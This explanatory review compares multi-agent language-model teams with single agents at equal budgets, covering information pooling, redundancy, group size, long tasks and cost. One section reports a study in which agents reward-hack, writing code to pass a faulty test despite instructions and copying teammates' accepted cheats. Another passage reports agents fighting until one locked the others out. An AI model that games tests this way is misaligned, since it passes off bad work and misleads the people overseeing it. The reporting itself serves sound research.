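Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more tightly on a narrower task. Their questions, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director, required linking several facts. The agents had no search tools, so they had to reason from what they knew.

Each system had the same budget of *thinking tokens*, the ones a model writes while it reasons, leaving out the question and the final answer. The single agent could spend all of them on one line of thought. Teams had to share them. Tran and Kiela tried five designs, in which agents:

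- took successive steps toward the answer
- worked on separate parts at the same time
- played different roles, such as fact-finder and sceptic
- debated
- answered independently and let a judge choose

The experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models. The single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the lowest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.0%.

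Some of the scores described as "indistinguishable" differ by a sizeable amount. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, debate scored 66% on one of the two benchmarks and the single agent scored 60%. But the budgets may not have been equal for the Gemini models. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent's visible reasoning tends to stop well short of the budget, while a team makes several calls and so produces more reasoning under the same nominal limit. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering often helped the Gemini models, which suggests that some of a team's advantage came from making a model think for longer.

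Their explanation for the overall result is that summaries can't add information, as in Liu and colleagues' trees, so an agent that makes perfect use of its context gains nothing by splitting up the work. But real models overlook things, especially in long or cluttered texts. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams overtook the single agent when the researchers heavily corrupted the input. Splitting up the work helped them pick out what was relevant. Teams also gained more when they used weaker models.

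### Equal calls

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) measured the budget in calls to the model instead of tokens. Every agent ran the same model with 7 billion parameters, "frozen" meaning that the researchers didn't train it further. In the team, a planner set goals, an executor chose each action and a critic offered a correction when progress stalled. The single agent was an executor working alone. The researchers then searched automatically for better prompts, using the same total number of calls for the team as for the single agent.

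On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, better prompts raised the single agent's success rate from 65.7% to 75.4%. The team reached 76.9% but needed 32.2 calls per task, compared with 18.0 for the single agent. The prompt search had improved only the executor's prompt and left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. The planner and critic still sent advice, but it never changed the executor's decision.

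With 134 tasks, the team could plausibly have a true advantage of up to about seven percentage points, so the paper's title is a bit too strong. But this team had little chance of doing much better, because its critic was the same small model as its executor and had no extra way to find out whether an action was good. In another test, a simulated online shop, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, though that difference could be due to chance.

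### Small models against a larger one

One study seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to the conference abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), teams of small models "consistently outperform" much larger single models on tasks that need tools, even when the larger models also have the tools.

*Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that may require searching the web, reading files or running code. A model with 4 billion parameters and tools scored 18.2%, ahead of a model with 32 billion parameters and no tools, which scored 12.7%. The larger model reached 25.5% when it had the same tools and division of roles, so the results are evidence for tools more than for teamwork.

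The later version has a fairer comparison, between a team of 8-billion-parameter agents and a single 32-billion-parameter agent with tools. Each answered 23.0% of the GAIA questions correctly. The team was clearly ahead only on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, where its orchestrator worked alone, without calling on any other agent. The advantage there seems to come largely from how the orchestrator kept notes, which a single agent could do in the same way. The orchestrator worked from a plan and a short record of its progress instead of rereading everything, and without this record its score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%.

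A tie with a model four times the size is still useful because the team was faster. It took an average of 14.9 seconds per GAIA question, compared with 90.1 seconds for the large single agent. The small model working alone with tools took 52.8 seconds, so the team saved time through the way it worked as well as by using a smaller model.

Żywot and colleagues also found that the team's performance depended mainly on the orchestrator's ability. Letting the orchestrator reason before acting helped most, while letting its helpers do so helped little and sometimes hurt performance. A laboratory might conclude that it should use its best model as the orchestrator and cheaper models for everything else, as Anthropic did in its research system.

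But Kim and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction on BrowseComp-Plus. A weaker Claude model directing stronger ones scored 42%, compared with 37% for a stronger one directing weaker ones. Models from OpenAI and Google showed the same pattern, with gaps of two and five points. These gaps are small enough to be chance. The results may also differ because of what the helpers were asked to do. In Żywot and colleagues' system, a helper ran one search or wrote one piece of code and then reported back, which left most of the difficult decisions to the orchestrator. Helpers' ability should matter more if they have to decide what to search for next and which sources to believe.

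### What counts as an equal budget

The definition of an equal budget varies between these studies and can change the result. Suppose a single agent writes 500 tokens at each of ten steps, and before each step it rereads everything it has written so far. In total, it writes 5,000 tokens and rereads 22,500. Five agents taking two steps each also write 5,000 tokens. Together they reread 2,500 tokens during those steps, and one of them reads another 5,000 to combine the results. The two budgets are equal if only written tokens count, but the single agent reads three times as many tokens as the team.

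Counting only thinking tokens would therefore favour the single agent in this example, while counting every token in full would favour the team. A dollar budget often falls in between, because companies tend to charge less for text that a model has recently read. Counting calls doesn't measure how much a model reads or writes.

Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. The teams also had nearly the same success rate but about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. According to the main text, the maximum number of steps was matched too, but in the appendix a single agent gets at most 10 steps and the helpers in a centralised team get up to 45. If the teams did have a larger budget, their failure at PlanCraft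 looks even worse, and the finance result looks less impressive, since a single agent might have found many more company filings in 45 steps.

The size of the budget also matters. In the same experiments, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the trend implies about 157 turns for a team of ten. If the team shared 4,800 tokens, it would have about 30 per turn, barely enough for a sentence. The Navier–Stokes team had about 13 million tokens for each of its 10,000 agents. A large team that does badly on a small budget may do well on a large one, particularly on work that takes many hours, and experiments with a few thousand tokens can't test this. None of these studies trained its agents to work together, as OpenAI now sometimes does.

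If the budget is time, teams have an advantage because their agents can work in parallel. A company that needs an answer by the afternoon may sensibly choose a team that uses four times as many tokens as a single agent, but being faster doesn't make the team more capable than one agent given the same number of tokens and a week to use them.

### Tasks and models that suit a team

When the budgets are roughly comparable, the papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Tran and Kiela's questions form chains where each fact is needed to find the next, and the whole chain fits easily in one agent's context. PlanCraft's steps also depend on each other. Financial research and long lists of companies split into parts that agents can investigate separately, and each part may involve more reading than one agent can handle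 well. Teams do best when the task splits up like this or when the input is too messy for one agent to use well.

How much a team helps also depends on the model's ability relative to the task, so stronger models don't always gain less. A model that already solves most of a benchmark has little left to gain, and a team may introduce new mistakes on tasks the model could do alone. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, all of which scored higher on a general index of ability than any model in the main experiment. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best team, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2, which started at 45%, gained only three points. Choosing the best of four teams exaggerates these gains somewhat, but the two Gemini models clearly still benefited from working in teams.

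So teams seem to stop helping capable models on tasks the models can already do fairly well alone. As models improve, this will be true of more tasks, but teams may start to help on harder tasks that were once out of reach. If so, the threshold will keep moving to harder work, and forecasters shouldn't expect teams to become useless just because they no longer help on today's benchmarks.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a team will help, either. Dylan and colleagues' small model did badly in the online shop, and adding a planner and a critic didn't raise its score. The extra agents have to contribute something the first one lacks, whether they read a different part of the material, check its work reliably or offer a better idea. A weak model has more room for improvement, but its teammates may be too weak to help.

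## Experiments on how teams of agents lose information

In most of the equal-budget experiments, any one agent could have found everything it needed. But members of a real team often know different things. For example, one may have read the server logs and another the customer complaints. Dividing up the reading is one of the best reasons to have a team, but it helps only if the agents tell each other what matters. Several recent experiments have tested how well they do this.

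### The hidden-profile experiment

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard test, called a *hidden profile*, in 1985. Everyone in the group knows the facts that favour a wrong choice, while the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. Members can't work out the answer alone, and they don't know which of their facts the others lack.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which a group of four must choose a safe place to go. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and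 another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Each of these facts seems minor alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

People also find it hard to pool facts, though on three such tasks they did it better than agents running GPT-4.1. People in groups chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts from the start. The agents went from under 1% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts, so they were better than people at using the facts.

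Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Teams averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew and tended to settle on whatever the shared facts suggested. Human groups have a similar habit. They spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member has, according to a 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026).

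Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 runs. For most models, the group chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, while groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right.

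Most of these groups would have done better by tossing a coin, which would have been right half the time. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose the shared facts to be misleading. For the same reason, the scores don't show how often agents lose a decisive fact in ordinary work, where the shared facts probably point the right way more often than not. For a problem this small, giving one agent all the facts is an easy remedy. Teams become necessary when there is too much for one agent to read, and these tests don't cover that case.

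### How many agents a team is worth

Even when agents all have the same facts, they may add little to each other's work because they think alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, try to measure how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The title refers to the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who found over a century ago that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. The method starts from the formula for correlated estimates, in which n agents are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and lets the correlation ρ change with the size of the team:

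ρ = c × n^(−β)

Here c sets how similar the agents' answers are, and β sets how quickly that similarity fades as the team grows. If β is 0, the similarity never fades, and no team is worth more than 1/c agents. If β is between 0 and 1, a bigger team is always worth more, but its worth grows more slowly than its size. If β is 1 or more, a team's worth grows in proportion to its size.

A laboratory can estimate c and β from a small pilot. It runs teams of two, three and five agents on a few hundred questions and counts how many different answers each team gives. The count is 1 if all the agents agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and between 1 and 2 if that split is uneven. It is defined as 2 raised to the entropy of the answers in bits. The laboratory averages the counts for each team size, fits c and β to the averages, and uses the formula to predict how larger teams will do.

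For a small Qwen model debating difficult arithmetic problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate that c is 0.57 and β is close to 0. With these values, a team of five is worth about 1.5 agents and a team of thirty about 1.7, compared with a measured 1.79 for thirty. Across three families of open-weight models, predictions from small pilots were off by 5–12% on average. However, the pilot measurements in the paper's worked example don't produce the fit it reports. They would make a team of five worth 3.25 agents, so the arithmetic needs checking before anyone adopts the method.

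A bigger problem is that different answers aren't the same as independent evidence. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the count can't exceed four, so there would be a ceiling even if every agent guessed at random. Thirty agents that all find the right answer count as one, which is probably part of why stronger models appear to have lower ceilings. For example, five copies of a reasoning model that was right 87% of the time alone counted as only 1.02 agents after a debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that agents tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, so the redundancy is real even though its size is uncertain.

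Their comparison of ways to revise an answer is more informative. After answering a question, an agent read either its teammates' answers (debate), its own earlier answer, or answers to unrelated questions, and then answered again. In teams of thirty, debate raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 10% to 26%, but having agents reread their own answers raised it to 28%. The gain therefore seems to have come from reconsidering the question, with little or no contribution from the teammates' answers.

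Debate made the agents agree more. On a set of graduate-level science questions, all thirty agents gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time after debating, 35% after rereading their own answers, and 11% after reading unrelated answers. Accuracy was nearly the same after debate (32%) as after rereading (31%). Debate removed much of the disagreement that might have warned somebody to check the answer.

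Letting each agent see fewer teammates' answers changed little when there were more rounds to compensate. Reading two teammates' answers in each of six rounds produced about as much agreement as reading four in each of three. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect that filtering answers through a verifier would help, but didn't test it. Only mixing models raised the estimated ceiling. Replacing an all-Qwen team with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents raised it from 1.7 to 2.9 agents on arithmetic and from 1.2 to about 1.8 or 1.9 on the two multiple-choice tests.

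The case for mixing is weaker than these figures suggest, because Qwen agents were usually the most alike of the three. Thirty Ministral agents gave slightly more varied answers than thirty mixed agents on all three tests. Still, agents from different families agreed less often than agents from the same family, which is consistent with their mistakes overlapping less.

### Groups of 4 to 128 agents

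*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studied the effect of group size when each member sees something different. Each agent saw a random piece covering one-sixteenth of a hidden flag, and the group had to identify the country from a list of 28. In the main experiment, GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, and one agent in each pair told the other its guess and a one-sentence reason. The researchers ran about 40 games at each of six group sizes.

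The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16. With so few games, the true peak could easily be at a neighbouring size, and Shaw warns in NTT Research's own summary, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, that the number is specific to this task, model and design. The way the groups failed changed much more clearly with group size. The table gives its shares as ranges because they depend on how much agreement counts as a consensus and how many agents count as a camp.

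| Agents in the group | Consensus on the right country | Consensus on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The flags of France and Peru show how camps form. Both have red and white vertical stripes, but only France's has blue. Suppose each agent sees one piece of a French flag, and that one piece in five proves the flag is French while one in twenty looks convincingly Peruvian. In a group of 4, there is a 59% chance that at least one agent has proof and a 19% chance that at least one has a misleading piece. In a group of 16, the chances are 97% and 56%. In a group of 64, they are nearly 100% and 96%. Agents with a piece that seems clear mostly keep their first opinion, so a large group nearly always contains committed supporters of both countries, who keep persuading the undecided.

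In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, this explains the camps but not the fall in average accuracy. To reproduce the fall, they also have to assume that undecided agents accept claims for one country more readily than claims for the other, and to account for how misleading each game's pieces were.

Pavlova and Tanaka point out that a split group has one advantage over a unanimously wrong one, because some of its members still have the right answer. Anyone who sees a 60–40 split also knows to look again, but many teams report only a single answer.

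Mixing models helped here too. In groups of eight where all the agents could see each other's guesses, the best teams combined GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4. Working alone, the two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually matched its piece of the flag, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the piece ruled out. But when GPT-5.4 had an ambiguous piece and saw a guess that conflicted with that piece, it was more likely than GPT-4o to consider other countries that fitted the piece instead of copying the guess.

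Telling agents in these groups to give more weight to the others' guesses also raised the average share of right answers from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, the strongest version of this advice did worse than a milder one, presumably because a mistake could spread before anyone had heard the evidence against it.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

The information agents pass to each other isn't always useful. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

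Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

This behaviour is a *team-level property*, meaning that it belongs to a group and can't be predicted just by testing the members individually, although a better test of single agents would have caught some of it. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Developers could therefore learn a good deal by giving a single agent the kind of information it would get from a team, including other agents' graded work, as Vaid recommends.

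Models also differed widely. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

Honest agents in these teams were in much the same position as someone with the decisive fact in a hidden profile. They knew the test was wrong and had to persuade teammates who could see evidence pointing the other way. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated. One likely reason is that the record still showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

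Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends on the task.

These results matter for measuring teams as well as for safety. If one agent finds a trick that satisfies an automatic test and the others copy it, the team's score rises even though its work hasn't improved. Researchers who compare teams with single agents need hidden tests, or they may mistake a shared trick for a benefit of cooperation.

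### Does cooperation come from ability or from training?

The differences between models suggest that these losses aren't permanent, but it is less clear what reduces them. Anthropic reports that hidden-profile scores rise with a model's intelligence, but also concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge" from greater intelligence. The trend depends heavily on Mythos 5, which scored far above the other models, and Azhar and Warren (2026) say in *Why one AI is better than four* that the reason it did so well is unknown. In Li and colleagues' larger set of older models, neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its teams did.

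Agents running newer models seem to get along better. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agents either fought until one locked the others out or never resolved the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. But successive models differ in both ability and training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

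The best evidence that training matters by itself comes from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained three small models to share what they know. The agents had to pick the best of several options from a table of ratings, but each could see only part of the table. A computer calculated how much each message should raise the other agents' confidence in the right option, and rewarded the sender accordingly. For example, a message that doubled the probability of the right option for two teammates was worth two units. Agents also earned rewards for asking useful questions and for using the answers, and lost points for making up ratings.

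All three models then improved on seven kinds of team task they hadn't trained on, including Li and colleagues' hidden profiles. Their general abilities stayed about the same, so a model can learn to cooperate better without becoming larger or generally smarter. These models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and probably had a lot of room to improve, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a leading model as much.

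Laboratories are already trying related methods. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a bonus for collaboration, and a 2025 study found that models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately. A laboratory could help settle the question by publishing a large model's hidden-profile scores before and after team training, and the scores of stronger models without it. If scores rose with model strength even without team training, ability would explain much of the improvement. Until then, it would be risky to assume that future teams will lose as much information as today's.

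An agent that always believes a lone dissenter will do well on hidden profiles but will be easy to fool, so simply training agents to trust each other more wouldn't be enough. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Since Mythos 5 did well on both tests, it seems to be better at judging whom to believe, which could come from greater ability, training, or both.

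## Experiments that add agents on long tasks

Most of the experiments so far gave agents short tasks, often with only a few thousand tokens to use. Agents can now work on one problem for hours, which gives them time to try an approach, see how it fails and tell each other about it. But the results of long tasks are easy to misread, because a team that is ahead after two hours may only be faster at reaching a result that a single agent would reach later.

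Plotting the score against time helps show what the extra agents add. They add *speed* if the team's score rises earlier but a lone agent eventually matches it, and *reach* if the lone agent's score levels off below the team's however long it runs. Most experiments end after a fixed time or budget, so they can measure speed fairly well but rarely prove a difference in reach.

### Where the curves meet

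AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, compares teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Most of the gain came from increasing the team from 1 agent to 10. The team of 100 was ahead after two hours, but the teams of 10 and 30 later caught up, so beyond ten agents the main benefit was speed. It is harder to tell whether the gain from 1 to 10 was also mainly speed, because ten agents do roughly ten times as much work per hour as one.

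Results on ProgramBench show a clearer gain in speed. In this benchmark, an agent gets a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a team of three agents reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent. Near the end of the run, both scores levelled off and converged, so the team got the same result sooner but used more tokens.

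On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the results in the same system card are more mixed. A single agent limited to 10 million tokens scored 84.3%. A team of five agents, each limited to one million, scored 85.4% in a fifth of the time. The 1.1-point difference could easily be due to chance. The limits may also account for some of the time saved, because on a problem that neither can solve, the single agent may keep going until it has used 10 million tokens, while each member of the team has to stop after one million.

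The team also saved more time on harder problems. It was typically about three times as fast on problems that earlier Claude models had solved in less than half of their attempts, and no faster on the easiest. An orchestrator that sent out helpers and waited for their reports scored 88.5%, and its lead over the single agent is probably not due to chance. But the orchestrator had no token limit and every helper started with an empty context, so extra compute and fresh contexts might explain the gain just as well as cooperation does.

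*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski et al., 2026) proposes applying the tools computer scientists use for networks of machines to teams of agents. One of these is Amdahl's law, which limits a team's speedup according to how much of the work must be done in order. In a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, a speedup of 1.8 with three agents means that about two-thirds of the work on ProgramBench ran in parallel. If that share stayed the same, ten agents would be 2.5 times as fast as one, a hundred would be 2.9 times as fast, and no team could be more than three times as fast.

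On the hard BrowseComp problems, a threefold speedup with five agents implies that about five-sixths of the work ran in parallel, which would limit the speedup to sixfold however many agents were added. Both estimates rest on a single team size and count time lost to messages as sequential work. They still suggest that web searching is easier to divide among agents than programming.

### A second attempt or shared work

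A team of two agents can beat a single agent even if its members share no useful information, because it has two chances and can submit the better result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues ran enough agents, alone and in teams, to separate this effect from the benefit of sharing information.

The researchers used 12 tasks on which a computer can score any submission. The tasks included writing faster programs for AI chips, locating a source of groundwater pollution from readings in wells, and filling gaps in a Lean proof. Most agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and had 12 hours. For each task, the researchers ran about a hundred agents alone and about ten teams of ten. Teammates worked in separate workspaces and shared a forum, with no leader and no assigned roles.

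One of the tasks was to train a program that classifies items in a network. A lone agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and only 52.7 after 12. When two agents worked separately for six hours each, also 12 agent-hours in total, the better of the two averaged 57.6. A team of two averaged 57.4. So a second attempt raised the score far more than another six hours on the first one, and sharing did not measurably improve it. This comparison covers only one task, and agents that expected to have 12 hours may have spent the first six differently from agents with a six-hour deadline.

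A lone agent would also have averaged about 57.6 if it had started over after six hours, without looking at its earlier work, and submitted the better of its two results. Similarly, one agent could match the best of a hundred separate agents by starting over a hundred times. Running separate attempts on more agents therefore gets the same result sooner.

Sharing mattered more in larger teams. On the classification task, one agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten separate agents 69.1, and a team of ten 79.0. Of the team's 27-point gain over one agent, about 17 points came from more attempts and 10 from sharing. The table gives the same comparison for five of the 12 tasks. Units differ between rows, and higher scores are better.

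| Task | One agent | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying items in a network | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a Lean proof | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Speeding up one layer of a language model | 7.3 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
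| Speeding up text generation | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

A team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. Ten teams of ten beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12. Teams did badly at speeding up text generation, where almost every attempt failed completely and agents had little to share.

Wang and colleagues explain why several small teams do so well with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

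μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten attempts to a hundred therefore adds slightly less than one standard deviation. On the classification task, σ is 11.8 for a lone agent, so the formula predicts that the best of a hundred will score 81.7, very close to the measured 81.5.

A laboratory that groups its hundred agents into teams of ten gets ten attempts instead of a hundred. If teams' scores varied as much as individuals' do, this would lower its best score on the classification task by about 11 points. But a team's average score is 27 points higher than an individual's, so grouping the agents is still well worthwhile. The formula correctly predicts which arrangement does better on nine of the 12 tasks. It is less accurate when many attempts fail or when scores cluster just below a limit.

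The study's best evidence that teams can get further than separate agents comes from such a limit, on the task of speeding up a layer of a language model. Many separate agents got stuck just below 12 runs per millisecond, and the best of a hundred reached 11.8. The average team of ten reached 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat the best separate agent. An agent that started over a hundred times, forgetting everything in between, would probably do worse in 1,200 hours than a typical team did in 120 agent-hours. The researchers excluded runs that exploited a known flaw in the scoring, so it is less likely that the teams did better by sharing a cheat, though the agents may have found a flaw that nobody noticed.

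The team's advantage in the Lean experiment looks more like a gain in speed, even though its lead is larger. Once an agent has filled a gap in the proof it stays filled, so ten agents can work on different gaps and post their solutions. A lone agent filled 3.5% of the gaps in 12 hours. If it could keep up that pace for 120 hours, it would fill 35%, more than the average team's 23.2%. It might well slow down after the easy gaps, but the experiment didn't run long enough to show whether it would.

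*Scaling discovery through test-time communication* (2026), which Wang and colleagues compare with their own results, appears to offer a more direct example of reach. Park and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, had up to five identical agents record verified progress in a shared log. The teams' advantage over the same number of separate agents was larger with five agents than with three, and on one task only a team finished. But if five separate agents each have a one-in-ten chance of finishing a task, all five will fail 59% of the time, so it takes many more than five failures to show that a task is beyond a lone agent.

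### Bigger teams and better models

Adding agents to a single team eventually made it perform worse. Wang and colleagues ran teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and scores on all four fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8–30%. Copying is a likely reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a different one. Separate teams can't copy each other, so a mistake or dead end in one doesn't affect the rest.

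There is little evidence about very large teams, because the researchers ran each team of 100 only once or twice per task. The forum's index also showed these teams only the newest and unread posts, so they may have lost track of earlier discoveries. On the classification task, two teams of 50 both got perfect scores. The best team size probably depends on the task and on how well members can find each other's work.

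Putting one agent in charge also hurt. On the pollution task, the best of ten teams with a manager scored 68.4, below the 76.5 average for teams without one. Workers had to wait for instructions and never heard from each other. Managers don't always hurt, though, since Anthropic's best BrowseComp result came from a team with an orchestrator. This may be because a web search splits into parts that helpers can finish alone, while agents tuning the same program can all use a trick that one of them discovers.

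Using a stronger model often removed the need for a team. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents did about a point better than teams on the Lean proof and tied with them on three others. The most striking difference was on a cybersecurity task scored from 0 to 16. With a hundred Qwen agents, the best separate agent reached 6 and the best team of ten reached 7, while DeepSeek agents reached 16 with or without teams.

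Teams still helped DeepSeek on some tasks, including the pollution task and the language-model layer. They can also be good value. Ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. When Wang and colleagues compared five Sol agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. On the Lean proof, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams beat five Sol agents by 52.0 to 47.9. Sol's results varied little from run to run, so extra attempts didn't help it much.

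On the cybersecurity task, by contrast, Qwen seems to have been below the entry threshold. Its chance of getting far was apparently too small for a hundred agents to make up for it.

### Paying for a better result

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict Anthropic's finding that a team of agents on ProgramBench was faster than a single agent but ended up no better. It reports that teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single agent, at three to seven times the cost, and that most of the teams took longer.

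Much of the difference is probably due to how hard the lone agent worked. Anthropic ran its agents at maximum effort until their scores leveled off. Samway and colleagues used medium effort, and their lone agent made only about 20 tool calls (such as running a command) per task, compared with 44 to 140 for the teams. It may have stopped long before it ran out of useful things to try. The teams' gains were also largest on the easier tasks, which suggests that they were mostly finishing work that a more persistent agent could have done.

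The teams were slow because the lead agent often waited for its helpers. With only brief instructions, teams whose lead waited took 3.5 times as long as a single agent, and teams whose lead kept working took 1.4 times as long. But the faster teams scored about six points lower. In the runs the researchers inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its helpers had reported. Telling the lead to collect every report before acting or finishing closed the gap in scores, but the team then took 3.1 times as long as a single agent.

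Samway and colleagues also found that helpers were most useful before anyone had written any code. An agent on ProgramBench has to discover what the original program does by running it with different inputs, and several helpers can do this at once. When the lead used helpers only for this planning stage and wrote and tested the code itself, the team scored as well as one that used helpers throughout, at half the cost. On Commit0-Lite, a benchmark that supplies the outline of each program, helpers were more useful for writing code. This makes sense because the outline leaves less to discover, although the benchmark has only 16 tasks.

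Helpers running a cheaper model could also do the planning. A Sol lead with planners running GPT-5.6 Luna got 47.5% of the benefit of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna agents wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. Adding planners kept improving the score, while adding programmers or testers stopped helping beyond four. More programmers split the code into more files for the lead to combine, and more testers learned little new.

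So on this benchmark, adding agents could partly make up for a less capable model in gathering information, but not in writing the program. A forecaster estimating how far cheap agents can substitute for a better model should therefore consider each part of a job separately, because the answer for the whole job will depend on how much of it consists of looking things up or trying things out.

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, compares adding agents with making one agent think for longer. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, and other agents tested them by clicking through them. The lead agent in a team could have up to five helpers working at a time. The table gives the average score, the average cost per application and the median time.

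| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
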